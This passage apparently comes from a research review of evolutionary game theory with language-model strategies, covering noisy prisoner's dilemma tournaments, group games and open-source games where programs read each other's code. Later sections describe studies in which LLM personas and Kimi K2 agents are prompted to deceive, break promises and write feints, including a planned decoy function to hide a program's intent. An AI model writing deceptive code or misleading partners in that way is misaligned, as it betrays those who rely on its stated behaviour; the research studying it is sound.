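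Part of the change may come from the strategies, since the models wrote separate sets for the noisy games. Either way, a cooperative result in games without mistakes is weak evidence of how the same model's strategies will behave in games with them. Six of the 12 combinations of Chinese model and prompt exceeded 67% from an aggressive start with noise. Among the four other models, three did, at 70%, 73% and 77%, although the May study's text gives the count as two.

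### The number of cooperative wins

From an equal start without noise, cooperative strategies won most often in 10 of 12 cases in the May study and 6 of 12 in the study of Chinese models. This looks like a substantial difference.

The neutral strategies that a model writes usually cooperate almost as much as its cooperative ones, and the two earn nearly the same payoffs when they play each other. Once the aggressive strategies have died out, chance largely decides whether the neutral or the cooperative label wins. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the default prompt, neutral won only four more runs than cooperative out of 500. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5.4 Mini's refined strategies, where cooperative won 70% of runs and neutral 26%.

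Converting strategies from text to code also affects the count. In the May study, each company's own model converted its strategies into Python, so differences between companies could reflect the coding as well as the strategies. For the Chinese models, Zúñiga Bolívar used GPT-5.4 Mini to convert all the strategies. He then had DeepSeek V4 reconvert a random tenth of them and repeated the runs. The most common winner changed in five of 12 cases, always between cooperative and neutral, and the count rose from 6 to 9. Aggression's share of wins with the default prompt changed by at most four percentage points.

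That share is therefore the better basis for comparing models. With the default prompt, an equal start and no noise, the share was 1% for Qwen3-Max, 2% for Kimi K2.5, 8% for GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These four Chinese models averaged 5%, the same as the four models in the May study. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the individual lab matters more than the country.

The evidence for differences between labs is weaker than 500 runs suggest, because all 500 draw on the same 75 programs. More runs give a more exact result for those programs, but not for the model that wrote them. With Qwen3-Max and the default prompt, the 25 strategies within each attitude had practically the same cooperation rate, so the set may amount to little more than three distinct players. An error in the May study shows how easily a set can be unrepresentative. Two of Gemini 3.1 Pro's sets originally contained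 only 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. After they were replaced, the number of cooperative wins in that study rose from 9 to 10. To compare the models themselves, a researcher would have to generate several complete sets from each and measure how much the results vary between sets.

### Models that choose every move

A model that plays live can change its approach when the rules change, unlike a written program. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put live models into populations with ten classic strategies. The older pair of models was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer pair was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt contained the payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after any round.

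Most of their populations start with 24 players, two of each kind, and go through five phases. In each phase, everyone plays everyone else. The program then multiplies each kind's number of copies by the square of its average score divided by the average over all kinds. It rounds the result to a whole number, removes players from the lowest-scoring kind if there are too many, and fills any empty places with the highest-scoring kind.

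In theory, cooperation should depend heavily on the chance that a match ends after each round. Tit for tat needs at least a 2/3 chance of another round to resist simple exploiters, so cooperation is possible when the chance of ending is 10% or 25%. At 75%, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average. Always defect then scores an average of 5.33 points against tit for tat, while tit for tat scores only 4 against itself.

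The last column of the table shows the average change in the population over the four phase changes, measured as the distance between the lists of copy numbers for consecutive phases. Grim trigger cooperates until its opponent first defects, then defects for the rest of the match. The Bayesian player guesses which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays the best response.

| Chance of ending | Models | Most common at the end | Average change |
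|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Older | Win-stay lose-shift (6), grim trigger (5) | 2.17 |
| 10% | Newer | Bayesian (7), GPT-4o mini (3) | 1.82 |
| 10%, random player re-added | Newer | Bayesian (4), generous tit for tat (4) | 1.58 |
| 25% | Older | Tit for tat (3) | 0.35 |
| 25% | Newer | All kinds equal (2 each) | 0.00 |
| 75% | Newer | Gemini 2.5 Flash (16), suspicious tit for tat (8) | 5.37 |

The run with a 75% chance of ending went as theory predicts. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves when the chance of ending was 10%, in 77% when it was 25%, and in only 2% when it was 75%. In the 75% run it grew from two copies to 16, and the only other survivor was suspicious tit for tat, which also opens with a defection. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of its moves in that run, more than in the longer games, and died out after two phases because cooperating was no longer advantageous.

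In longer games, both models were hard to exploit. Payne and Alloui-Cros report how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. When each round had a 10% chance of being the last, GPT-4o mini cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, 16% after being exploited, 33% after exploiting the other player and 9% after mutual defection. If it always followed these averages and cooperated in the first round, a player that always defected would score about 18 points against it, and one that always cooperated would score about 29. No other strategy would score higher against it than constant cooperation, so the model passes an approximate best-reply test. But the averages combine very different opponents and ignore everything before the previous round, so an opponent might still be able to exploit patterns they leave out.

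### A mutation run with one mutant

In one run, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a random player back into the population in each phase, a step they call mutation. Cooperative strategies survived, and the population changed slightly less than in the ordinary runs with the same chance of ending.

This was an easy test. The random player was already in the starting population, and selection eliminated it in both ordinary 10% runs. It earns about 2.25 points per round from tit for tat, less than the 3 that cooperators earn from one another. It would earn an average of 4 from unconditional cooperators, but the starting population had none. The run shows that these reciprocators can withstand a small, steady inflow of one weak opponent, but it included no new strategies and no capable exploiter.

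After being exploited, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 11% of the time in this run, compared with 3% in the ordinary run. Payne and Alloui-Cros also think the models adapted to the noisier population, and they write that Gemini "learned to forgive" random defections. A different mix of opponents, or chance, is a more likely cause, because the models had no memory of earlier matches and their prompts described only the current one, so they couldn't have known that someone was adding random players.

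### Is cooperation most stable at 25%?

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that stability is U-shaped, because the populations changed least at a 25% chance of the game ending and more at 10% and 75%. They suggest that 25% is a balancing point, where the future matters enough to sustain cooperation but naive strategies still do badly.

Very few runs support this. Each condition had one run, which gives two ordinary runs at 10%, two at 25% and one at 75%. Both runs at 25% changed less than both at 10%, but that would happen one time in six if the chance of ending had no effect. The other side of the U depends on the single run at 75%.

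The rounding could also explain much of why so little changed at 25%. A kind with two copies gains a third only if its score is at least 12% above average, and loses one only if its score is more than 13% below. Rounding removes smaller differences in every phase, so they never add up. Without rounding, a kind that stayed 10% above average would grow from 2 copies to 4.3 over the four changes. With rounding, it stays at 2 unless it receives a place that another kind has left empty. The run with a score of 0.00 therefore shows only that no kind reached either threshold. In the other run at 25%, the only change was that one tit-for-tat player replaced one player of another kind.

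Even if the U shape were well supported, it would concern a different kind of stability. A population may stay unchanged because selection is weak, and it would then drift if copying involved chance. Repeating each condition many times, with larger populations and random copying, would show whether the pattern is real. That would require far more decisions from the models than the seven tournaments, which already took almost 32,000.

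The seventh tournament used mostly language models, with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian player and the random player. The random player died out, and the three language models cooperated in 93% to 96% of their moves. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, cooperating 63% of the time after being exploited. This did it little harm because there were so few exploiters, and it grew from four copies to five.

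### Selection calculated from a payoff table

An approach that takes less computation is to measure the payoffs for each pair of players and then calculate how selection would change a very large population. Tewolde and colleagues did this by applying replicator dynamics to the payoffs of six models in four social dilemmas. On their scale from full defection to full cooperation, the average fell from 7% to 2% in single-round games and rose from 59% to 99% in repeated games with the same partners. Selection strengthened whichever behaviour the rules rewarded, and in the repeated games it favoured the models that were good at sustaining cooperation. The calculation can't add new players, so it doesn't show whether the final population could resist one.

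*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used the same approach for three personas played by one model, Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The neutral persona only aims to maximise its payoff, the benevolent one refrains from deceiving or exploiting others, and the deceptive one misleads others for its own benefit. Pairs played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with 10% of moves reversed, either in silence or with a short message each round.

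Because there were only 15 games per pairing, they resampled the results 2,000 times and checked which populations could resist the other two personas. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86% of the samples and an all-deceptive one in 26%. With messages, deception died out and an all-benevolent population was stable in 70%. Honest players could use messages to explain an accidental defection, while deceptive players broke 84% of their promises to cooperate and lost their partners' trust.

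The stable population was not the most productive one. In the published payoffs, which appear to be for games with messages, neutral players earn 2.33 points per round from each other and benevolent players only 1.90. But a benevolent player earns 2.34 from a neutral one, so it can spread through a neutral population, lowering the average payoff. That advantage of 0.01 points per round is far too small to establish with 15 games per pairing, so the direction of selection between these two personas remains uncertain. Even with messages, the benevolent persona intended to cooperate in only 33% of rounds, and its play most resembled a harsh version of tit for tat.

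## Cooperation in small and large groups

In a two-player game, a player can respond to a defection by defecting against the other player. In a larger group, a player who retaliates by no longer contributing also hurts the members who are still cooperating, so strategies like tit for tat are harder to apply. Willis and colleagues (2026) studied how selection affects language models' strategies in groups of 4 and 64.

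### Three group games

In all three games, each player either cooperates or defects in every round. Games last 20 rounds by default. After each round, players learn how many others cooperated, but not which ones.

In the public goods game, each player has one unit to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all n players, including defectors, who kept their unit. If c players contribute, each contributor earns 2c/n and each defector earns 2c/n + 1. Everyone earns 2 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does.

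In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes and nothing otherwise. In either case, defectors also keep the 1 they didn't contribute. Average payoffs are highest when exactly half contribute, because further contributions don't increase the reward.

The common pool resource game is about harvesting something that regrows, such as a forest. The stock S starts at its maximum, K = 4n. A cooperator takes S/2n and a defector takes twice as much. If R is left after the harvest, the next round's stock is

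R + 2R(1 − R/K)

up to the maximum. If everyone cooperates, the group takes half the stock and it regrows completely, so each player earns 2 in every round. If everyone defects in the first round, each player earns 4 and nothing is left for the other 19 rounds.

### What the models wrote

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 selfish and 512 collective strategies for each game, 9,216 in total. The prompts used four words for each attitude, such as "opportunistic" for selfish and "altruistic" for collective. The strategies were then converted into Python programs.

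Willis and colleagues published the program closest to the average behaviour of its set for each model and attitude. The three selfish programs for the public goods game all defect in the first and last rounds, but can cooperate in between if enough others do. The three collective programs start by cooperating and keep cooperating despite a lot of defection. In a group of four, each continues as long as two of the other three players cooperate.

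This makes them easy to exploit. A player who always defects in a group with these three programs earns 2.5 points per round, compared with 2 for cooperating. The programs keep cooperating because each still has two other cooperators in its group. A population of typical collective programs would therefore fail a direct invasion test even in small groups.

### Five hundred users choosing an assistant

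The evolutionary part of the study models people who choose an AI assistant and tell it how to behave. Each of 512 simulated users has two genes, one for the model and one for the attitude, and plays with a program from the matching set. In each generation, users play four games in random groups, then revise their choices by Fermi imitation, which makes them more likely to copy a user who earned more. Each gene also has a 0.25% chance of mutating. Willis and colleagues ran the simulation for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each combination of game and group size.

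Welfare runs from 0%, the lowest average payoff a group could earn, to 100%, the highest. In groups of 4, populations reached 65% in the public goods game, 57% in the collective risk game and 91% in the common pool resource game. In groups of 64, the figures were 4%, 23% and 15%.

Repeating the experiment with 16 games per generation instead of four changed these figures by at most two percentage points. With 16 games, collective users made up 40%, 19% and 54% of the population in groups of 4, and 10%, 9% and 20% in groups of 64. If payoffs had no influence and mutation favoured neither attitude, the average would be 50%. Selection therefore worked against the collective attitude in two of the three games even in groups of 4.

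Much of the cooperation in small groups must have come from users who requested selfish programs. In the public goods game, the welfare percentage equals the percentage of cooperative moves. This was 63%, but only 40% of users requested collective programs. Even if those programs always cooperated, the selfish ones must have cooperated in at least 38% of their moves.

The 23% in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24% that a group of 64 scores when everyone defects, so it doesn't reflect successful cooperation. Universal defection scores above the minimum because the worst outcome is to have 31 contributors, one too few, whose contributions are all wasted. The evolved populations' lower score suggests that a few users were still contributing to a target their groups never reached.

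### The incentive to defect

In the public goods game, a contributor gets back 2/n of each unit contributed in a group of n. A player who switches to defection therefore gains 0.5 per round in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64.

The common pool resource game has a similar pattern, although the harm from defecting comes later. One defector among cooperators lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of 4 and by less than 1% in a group of 64. If the others always cooperated, a constant defector would earn about 46 points over 20 rounds in the small group and 79 in the large one, compared with 40 for cooperating. Defectors in the small group bear much of the damage themselves, which probably helps explain why welfare was so high there.

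Research without language models found the same decline. In *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*, Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015) simulated 100 players in randomly formed groups, also with Fermi imitation and doubled contributions. Of the five available strategies, a generous variant of tit for tat was the most common in groups of fewer than six. In larger groups, unconditional defectors and strategies that exploit others took over.

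They also derived the point at which this happens. Their generous strategy ensures that when cooperation falls short, the other players lose on average a fraction s of what the generous player loses. A lone defector in a population of generous players earns more than they do if

n > (2 − s)/(1 − s)

The simulated version used s = 0.8, so the limit is six players. A stricter strategy, with s closer to 1, can protect larger groups. Even groups of four weren't permanently safe, because unconditional cooperators spread by neutral drift and defectors then returned, as in the two-player game.

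Increasing the group size from 4 to 64 also reduces how much of each contribution returns to the contributor. To return half of each contribution in a group of 64, the multiplier would have to be 32 instead of 2. Hilbe and colleagues cite earlier work in which win-stay lose-shift remained successful in large groups if the multiplier grew in proportion to group size. Willis and colleagues' results therefore provide little evidence about large groups whose joint projects become more productive as they grow.

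### Selection between groups

Willis and colleagues explain the success of small groups partly by group selection. If half of the users start out collective, one in 16 groups of four would be entirely collective, compared with about one in 18 quintillion groups of 64. Entirely collective groups do well, so other users copy their members.

But lucky grouping isn't enough to make cooperation spread. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, proved that if groups form at random and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the only stable population consists entirely of defectors. Cooperators and defectors then have the same chance of joining any particular set of partners, and a defector earns more than a cooperator would with those partners. Defectors therefore earn more on average, however well the all-cooperator groups do. For example, each member of an all-cooperator group of four earns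 2 per round in the public goods game, but a defector who replaced one of them would earn 2.5.

Under Bergstrom's result, cooperation can survive in two ways. Cooperators can meet each other more often than they would by chance, which the random groups here rule out, or the game can stop being a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition can change the game in this way, because partners who respond to a contribution can make it benefit the contributor later. The benefit of small groups probably comes mostly from these responses, since one player's move is 1/3 of what each other player sees in a group of four and 1/63 in a group of 64.

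Welfare did not drop noticeably in the repeat with 16 games, which supports this reading. More games average out the luck of being grouped with cooperators, so welfare should have dropped if the populations had depended on that luck.

Comparisons between groups can still matter. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), five language models play a different collective risk game and choose every contribution themselves. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. Unless the loss is certain, players who contribute less than others in their group earn more on average, because the whole group faces the same risk.

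Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from these games to calculate which model would spread by imitation. In a population of six, which formed a single group, selection favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, it favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share, provided the risk was moderate or high. In the larger population, players can also copy someone whose whole group did well.

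This is consistent with Bergstrom, because the game isn't a prisoner's dilemma when every contribution is needed. With p = 0.9, a player in a group that exactly meets the target keeps 20 units. If that player contributed nothing, the group would miss the target and the player would keep 4 units on average.

### When most people cooperate

The collective risk game in Willis and colleagues' study has the same feature, but cooperation can still break down when most members cooperate. If three of four players contribute, each contributor earns 2 and the defector earns 3. Any one of the three could gain a point by no longer contributing, and the group would still succeed. If exactly two contribute, neither can gain by stopping, but the two defectors still earn more, so other users are likely to copy them. The users who copy them may then join groups that fail without their contribution.

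In a single round, a contribution costs 1 and brings its contributor 2 only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contribution short. When partners come at random from a large population, the chance of this in a group of four peaks at 44%, when a third of players contribute. The expected return is then 0.89, which is less than the cost. In a group of 64, the expected return is never more than about 0.20. So defection has the higher average payoff at any level of cooperation, unless players respond to what happened in earlier rounds.

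### Behavioural fingerprints

Willis and colleagues also recorded how every program behaves in a wide range of situations, including ones that might never come up in the simulations. They used a four-player game lasting seven rounds. A program receives only the number of its three opponents that cooperated, so each round has four possible results. There is one possible history before the first round, four before the second, 16 before the third and so on, for a total of 5,461. A program's fingerprint lists how often it cooperates after each history.

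The fingerprints show that the wording of a prompt can matter as much as its intended attitude. In the common pool resource game, all three models wrote strategies for the word "collective" that were closer to their selfish strategies than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". Gemini's selfish programs were much more likely than the others to cooperate in the first round, which helped groups of them to cooperate.

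A fingerprint covers only a small part of what a program can do. In a group of 64 there are 262,144 possible histories after just three rounds, and a program that behaves well with three partners may have a flaw that appears only with 63. Of the fingerprint's 5,461 entries, 4,096 describe the seventh and last round, when nearly all selfish programs defect, so a comparison that weights every entry equally would mostly measure behavior in that round. Many of the histories would also rarely occur, so two programs with very different fingerprints could earn the same payoffs.

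### How much depends on the selection rule

Willis and colleagues repeated the simulations with weaker and stronger selection. Each cell gives welfare and then the share of collective users, both in percent. The middle column comes from runs with 16 games per generation, and the other columns come from runs with four.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, groups of 4 | 71 / 53 | 63 / 40 | 49 / 18 |
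| Collective risk, groups of 4 | 67 / 26 | 57 / 19 | 56 / 24 |
| Common pool, groups of 4 | 83 / 61 | 90 / 54 | 94 / 12 |
| Public goods, groups of 64 | 19 / 23 | 4 / 10 | 1 / 4 |
| Collective risk, groups of 64 | 26 / 24 | 23 / 9 | 24 / 3 |
| Common pool, groups of 64 | 24 / 36 | 14 / 20 | 8 / 6 |

The difference between small and large groups is robust, but the makeup of the small-group populations can change with selection strength. In the common pool resource game, stronger selection nearly eliminated collective users while welfare rose to 94%. Users of Gemini's selfish programs, which preserve the stock well in small groups, made up 87% of that population. The number of collective users would therefore be a very misleading measure of how much that population cooperated.

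An earlier version of the study used six models, a 10% mutation rate and a rule that protected the 64 highest earners. In the public goods game, welfare in groups of four was 20%, compared with 65% in the later version. Because both the models and the selection rule changed, it isn't clear which caused the difference.

### What settling around an attractor means

Willis and colleagues use the term "attractor" for the typical mix to which each population keeps returning. Because they repeated each condition 100 times, this is stronger evidence of a predictable long-run share of cooperation than a single long run would give. Mutation also tests the mix continually. If it can affect every user in every generation, it changes about 5,000 genes over a run.

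But these mutations only move users among six combinations of model and attitude. No model writes a new strategy during the run, so none can design an exploiter for the programs that have become common. As in the 2025 experiment, an unusually good exploiter can't spread on its own, because users copy only its model and attitude labels. The attractor is therefore evidence of stability only against these six combinations.

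Populations can also settle on a bad outcome, as those in groups of 64 did when they settled mostly on defection. In small groups, programs could be constantly replacing one another, with some exploiting others, even when the average is steady.

The players have no reputations, since nobody can tell who defected, and they can't communicate. With either, a group might be able to exclude a defector or agree on who should contribute in the collective risk game. In the earlier version, some of GPT-5 Mini's programs followed a contribution rota unknown to the other players, then defected to punish them for missing their turns. The simulated users also switch assistants freely and have no brand loyalty, which probably makes successful exploitation spread faster than it would among real customers.

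The runs started with users spread evenly over the models and attitudes, so they may not have reached other stable outcomes. A population that starts with nearly everyone cooperating might keep cooperating, especially in the common pool resource game with groups of four. Starting some runs with only collective users and others with only selfish ones would show whether they end up with the same mix.

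## Programs that can read each other's source code

In the experiments so far, players learned about a partner from its moves or from reports of its earlier moves. But if a strategy is written as a program, a partner could also read its code before the game begins. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code as input and then chooses the player's moves.

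Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, calls a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. This is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. Players can cooperate in such an equilibrium even in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where neither can retaliate later.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

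Tennenholtz's main example is a program that compares its source code with the other program's, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to 1984.

With the usual payoffs, two copies of this program earn 3 points each in a single round, so V(A, A) = 3 in the notation used earlier. Any other program B meets defection and earns at most 1, so V(B, A) ≤ 1. The program is therefore evolutionarily stable, unlike any pure strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without mistakes, because even a twin with slightly different text earns no more than a defector.

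The program can also spread among defectors. A single copy earns 1 point per game, the same as the defectors, but once there are two copies, they earn more than the defectors by cooperating with each other.

Its weakness is that it treats a copy with one renamed variable as a different program. The two versions work the same way but defect against each other. If a share x of the population uses the original and the rest use the renamed version, the original averages 1 + 2x points and the renamed version 3 − 2x. The more common version takes over, even if the other is an improvement. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare such a population to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

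A language model that rewrites code would cause this problem constantly. If it rewrote half the programs in a large population of exact copies, each in a different way, only about a quarter of pairs would still match and cooperate. Selection would favour the unchanged copies but would also remove every useful change.

Program equilibrium doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Tennenholtz proved that programs that compare their texts can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it can get no matter what the others do, which is 1 point here. For example, two identical programs could each cooperate half the time, earn an average of 2.25 points and punish any program whose text differs from theirs. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

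### Cooperation based on proofs

A more robust program would respond to what the opponent's code does, regardless of how that code is written. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A defector can't exploit FairBot, because no valid proof could show that the defector cooperates.

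Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although the reasoning seems circular because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. The proof relies on Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If a proof of it exists, FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can verify this from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate with each other.

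Defectors can still invade a population of FairBots indirectly. FairBot cooperates with unconditional cooperators, so they can spread among FairBots by drift. With the usual payoffs, once unconditional cooperators exceed half the population, a defector earns more than the 3 points per game that players get from mutual cooperation. For tit for tat in ten-round matches, the threshold was 44%.

PrudentBot, another program from the same study, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore exploits unconditional cooperators but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. FairBots can drift into a population of PrudentBots, but unconditional cooperators are at a disadvantage as long as any PrudentBots remain.

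Proofs about real programs are hard to find, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that they may be impossible to find for a large neural network. Even for simple programs, the search can take impractically long. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used language models to write most of a 159,000-line computer-checked formalisation of such games. They proved theorems about how the programs behave instead of running the searches, which would take too long.

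### Cooperation based on simulation

A program can also run the opponent's code to see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another one and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the simulated move.

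When two such programs meet, each run has a chance ε of being the last, so the chain of simulations ends after an average of 1/ε runs. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies that move, so both players cooperate. Renaming variables doesn't affect the outcome, because the program responds only to the opponent's behaviour.

Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, and the two deter exploitation under the same conditions, with 1 − ε in place of the chance of another round. The program cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε, so the defector averages 1 + 4ε points, which is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation if ε is below 1/2. If an opponent cooperates with probability q, the program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and full cooperation is the opponent's best reply only if ε ≤ 1/3. Like tit for tat, the program also lets unconditional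 cooperators drift in.

In larger groups, the simulations may never end. If each program simulates two others, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the number keeps growing. In a group of 64 where each program simulates all the others, ε would have to be at least 98% to prevent this. Cooper and colleagues avoid the problem by giving all programs the same sequence of random numbers, which sets the same limit for all of them on how many levels to simulate. They also prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve every equilibrium that comparing texts can.

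### Selection among programs that read code

Duclaux and colleagues tested whether selection favours such programs by applying replicator dynamics to eight fixed programs playing single-round games. The eight included programs that always cooperate, programs that always defect, programs that simulate their opponents, and a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

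Every randomly chosen starting population reached full cooperation. This result assumes one answer to an unsolved question about proof length, which affects two of the pairings. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation. In most populations, the FairBot version ended up coexisting with unconditional cooperators and a simulating program that is easier to exploit. All three earn 2 points from one another, so selection doesn't prevent drift between them. A constant defector earns 3 points from an unconditional cooperator and nothing from the other two, so it could invade if unconditional cooperators drifted above two-thirds of the population.

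They also gave the programs incomplete information about their opponents. Each program received a probability for every possible opponent, and cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with was high enough. Full cooperation appeared abruptly as information improved. With a required total of 80%, and signals based on how similarly programs behave, all the simulated populations defected when the signals removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and all cooperated at 48%. Programs that required certainty needed complete information to cooperate. So cooperation doesn't necessarily require programs to read each other perfectly, but it may require a minimum amount of information.

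### Predicting cooperation from code

Ordinary programs are poor at analyzing other programs. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes an open tournament from 2013 in which programs received each other's source code. The top three programs did not use this code and played randomly.

Language models are much better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested them on 239 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma from a public Python library. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In one version of the test, the researchers removed comments and replaced strategy names. In another, they also scrambled the names of variables and functions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the 12 models.

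| | Original code | Strategy names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, immediate answer | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning first | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Kimi K2, immediate answer | 80.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning first | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |

The exact-copy program stops working if a single variable is renamed, but scrambling every name lowered the prediction accuracy of Kimi K2 and o4-mini by less than four percentage points. Strategies that involve chance were harder to predict than deterministic ones.

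If two cooperative players each judged the other with 85% accuracy, and their errors were independent, both would be right only about 72% of the time.

The test also leaves out how a strategy responds to defection, which matters most for stability, so the correct answer is the same for tit for tat and always cooperate. People wrote the library's strategies to play well, not to mislead a reader, so a program designed to look cooperative could be much harder to classify.

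### Games between Kimi K2 agents

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs against each other. All of them ran on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with one of three objectives:

- Payoff maximisers try to get the highest score they can.
- Cooperative agents also try to maximise their score, but as cooperatively as possible and without deceiving or harming the opponent. They may defend themselves against exploitation.
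- Deceptive agents may mislead the opponent whenever it benefits them, including through the way they write their code.

Each pairing had ten runs of ten rewriting rounds. In each rewriting round, each agent saw the opponent's previous program and the full history, described a new strategy in words, and turned it into Python. The two new programs then played a game, during which each could read the other's current code.

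One of the games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid with one red and one blue coin. A player gets 1 point for collecting either coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. A new coin then appears at a random place. Cooperating means leaving the opponent's coins alone. If both players collected red and blue coins equally often, their combined score would average zero.

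In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over the ten rewriting rounds as agents settled on variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, they became more complex, then slightly simpler at the end. In both games, the programs inspected the opponent's current code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The agents instead adapted between games, using the opponent's previous program and the results.

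GPT-4o classified how each new program responded to the opponent's previous one. Only 9.9% of these programs showed no clear reaction. Cooperative agents mostly wrote countermeasures against exploitation, and sometimes copied the opponent's logic. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often, and only they used feints (programs designed mainly to mislead) with any frequency. Payoff maximisers mixed exploitation with defence.

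The count of feints may be too high because GPT-4o also read the agents' descriptions of their strategies, where the prompt told deceptive agents to explain any planned deception. In a published example from the Coin Game, a deceptive agent planned to predict the opponent's next step and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule. The finished program predicts the opponent's step but doesn't contain the decoy.

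### Payoffs and replicator dynamics

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner chart the payoffs for each pairing. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents. Payoff maximisers and deceptive agents exploited the cooperative agents somewhat, but the losses were moderate. Deceptive agents didn't substantially outperform their opponents in either game. Payoff maximisers were strongest in the Coin Game, while the ranking in the prisoner's dilemma depended on the pairing.

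The researchers then used average payoffs to calculate how selection would change a large population of the three types. In the Coin Game, payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. In the prisoner's dilemma, two populations were stable, one entirely cooperative and the other entirely deceptive. Either of these types can therefore resist a few agents of the other once it is common, so the outcome depends on the starting mix.

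Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperative agents did better in the prisoner's dilemma than in the Coin Game because strategies like tit for tat are effective and easy to program, whereas the Coin Game requires spatial planning. Defection may also be harder to recognise in the Coin Game, since a player who leaves the opponent's coin alone may be cooperating or may just be too far away to reach it.

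We also can't infer how much the population cooperates from which type wins. The deceptive agents' objective was still to maximise their score, and a variant of tit for tat often does well in the prisoner's dilemma. A population made up entirely of deceptive agents could therefore cooperate in many of its moves.

### What three fixed types leave out

The calculation uses one average payoff for each type of agent against each other type, although the agents kept changing their programs. Suppose a deceptive agent exploits a cooperative one for five rewriting rounds and earns 5 points per move. The cooperative agent then finds a countermeasure, and both defect for the remaining five rounds, earning 1 point per move. The deceptive agent's average is 3, the same as two cooperators earn from each other. The table of averages would show deception and cooperation doing equally well against cooperative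 agents, but a deceptive newcomer would earn only 1 point per move against agents that already had the countermeasure.

The agents also wrote each program for one known opponent. In a mixed population, a program would have to deal with many opponents, and an agent might write a different one if most of them were deceptive. The calculation uses fixed payoffs, so it can't account for that change. As with Willis and colleagues' attitude labels, it also doesn't allow an unusually good exploiter to spread on its own.

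A better invasion test would put the programs produced in the last rewriting round into a population that reproduces by copying code. Language models could then rewrite some of the copies, sometimes with the explicit aim of exploiting the most common program.

### Whether readable code makes cooperation more stable

In theory, readable source code makes cooperation possible in a single round, and programs based on proofs or simulation can recognise a cooperative partner even after its code has been rewritten. Lenient programs can still spread through the population by random drift unless the resident programs exploit them, as PrudentBot does.

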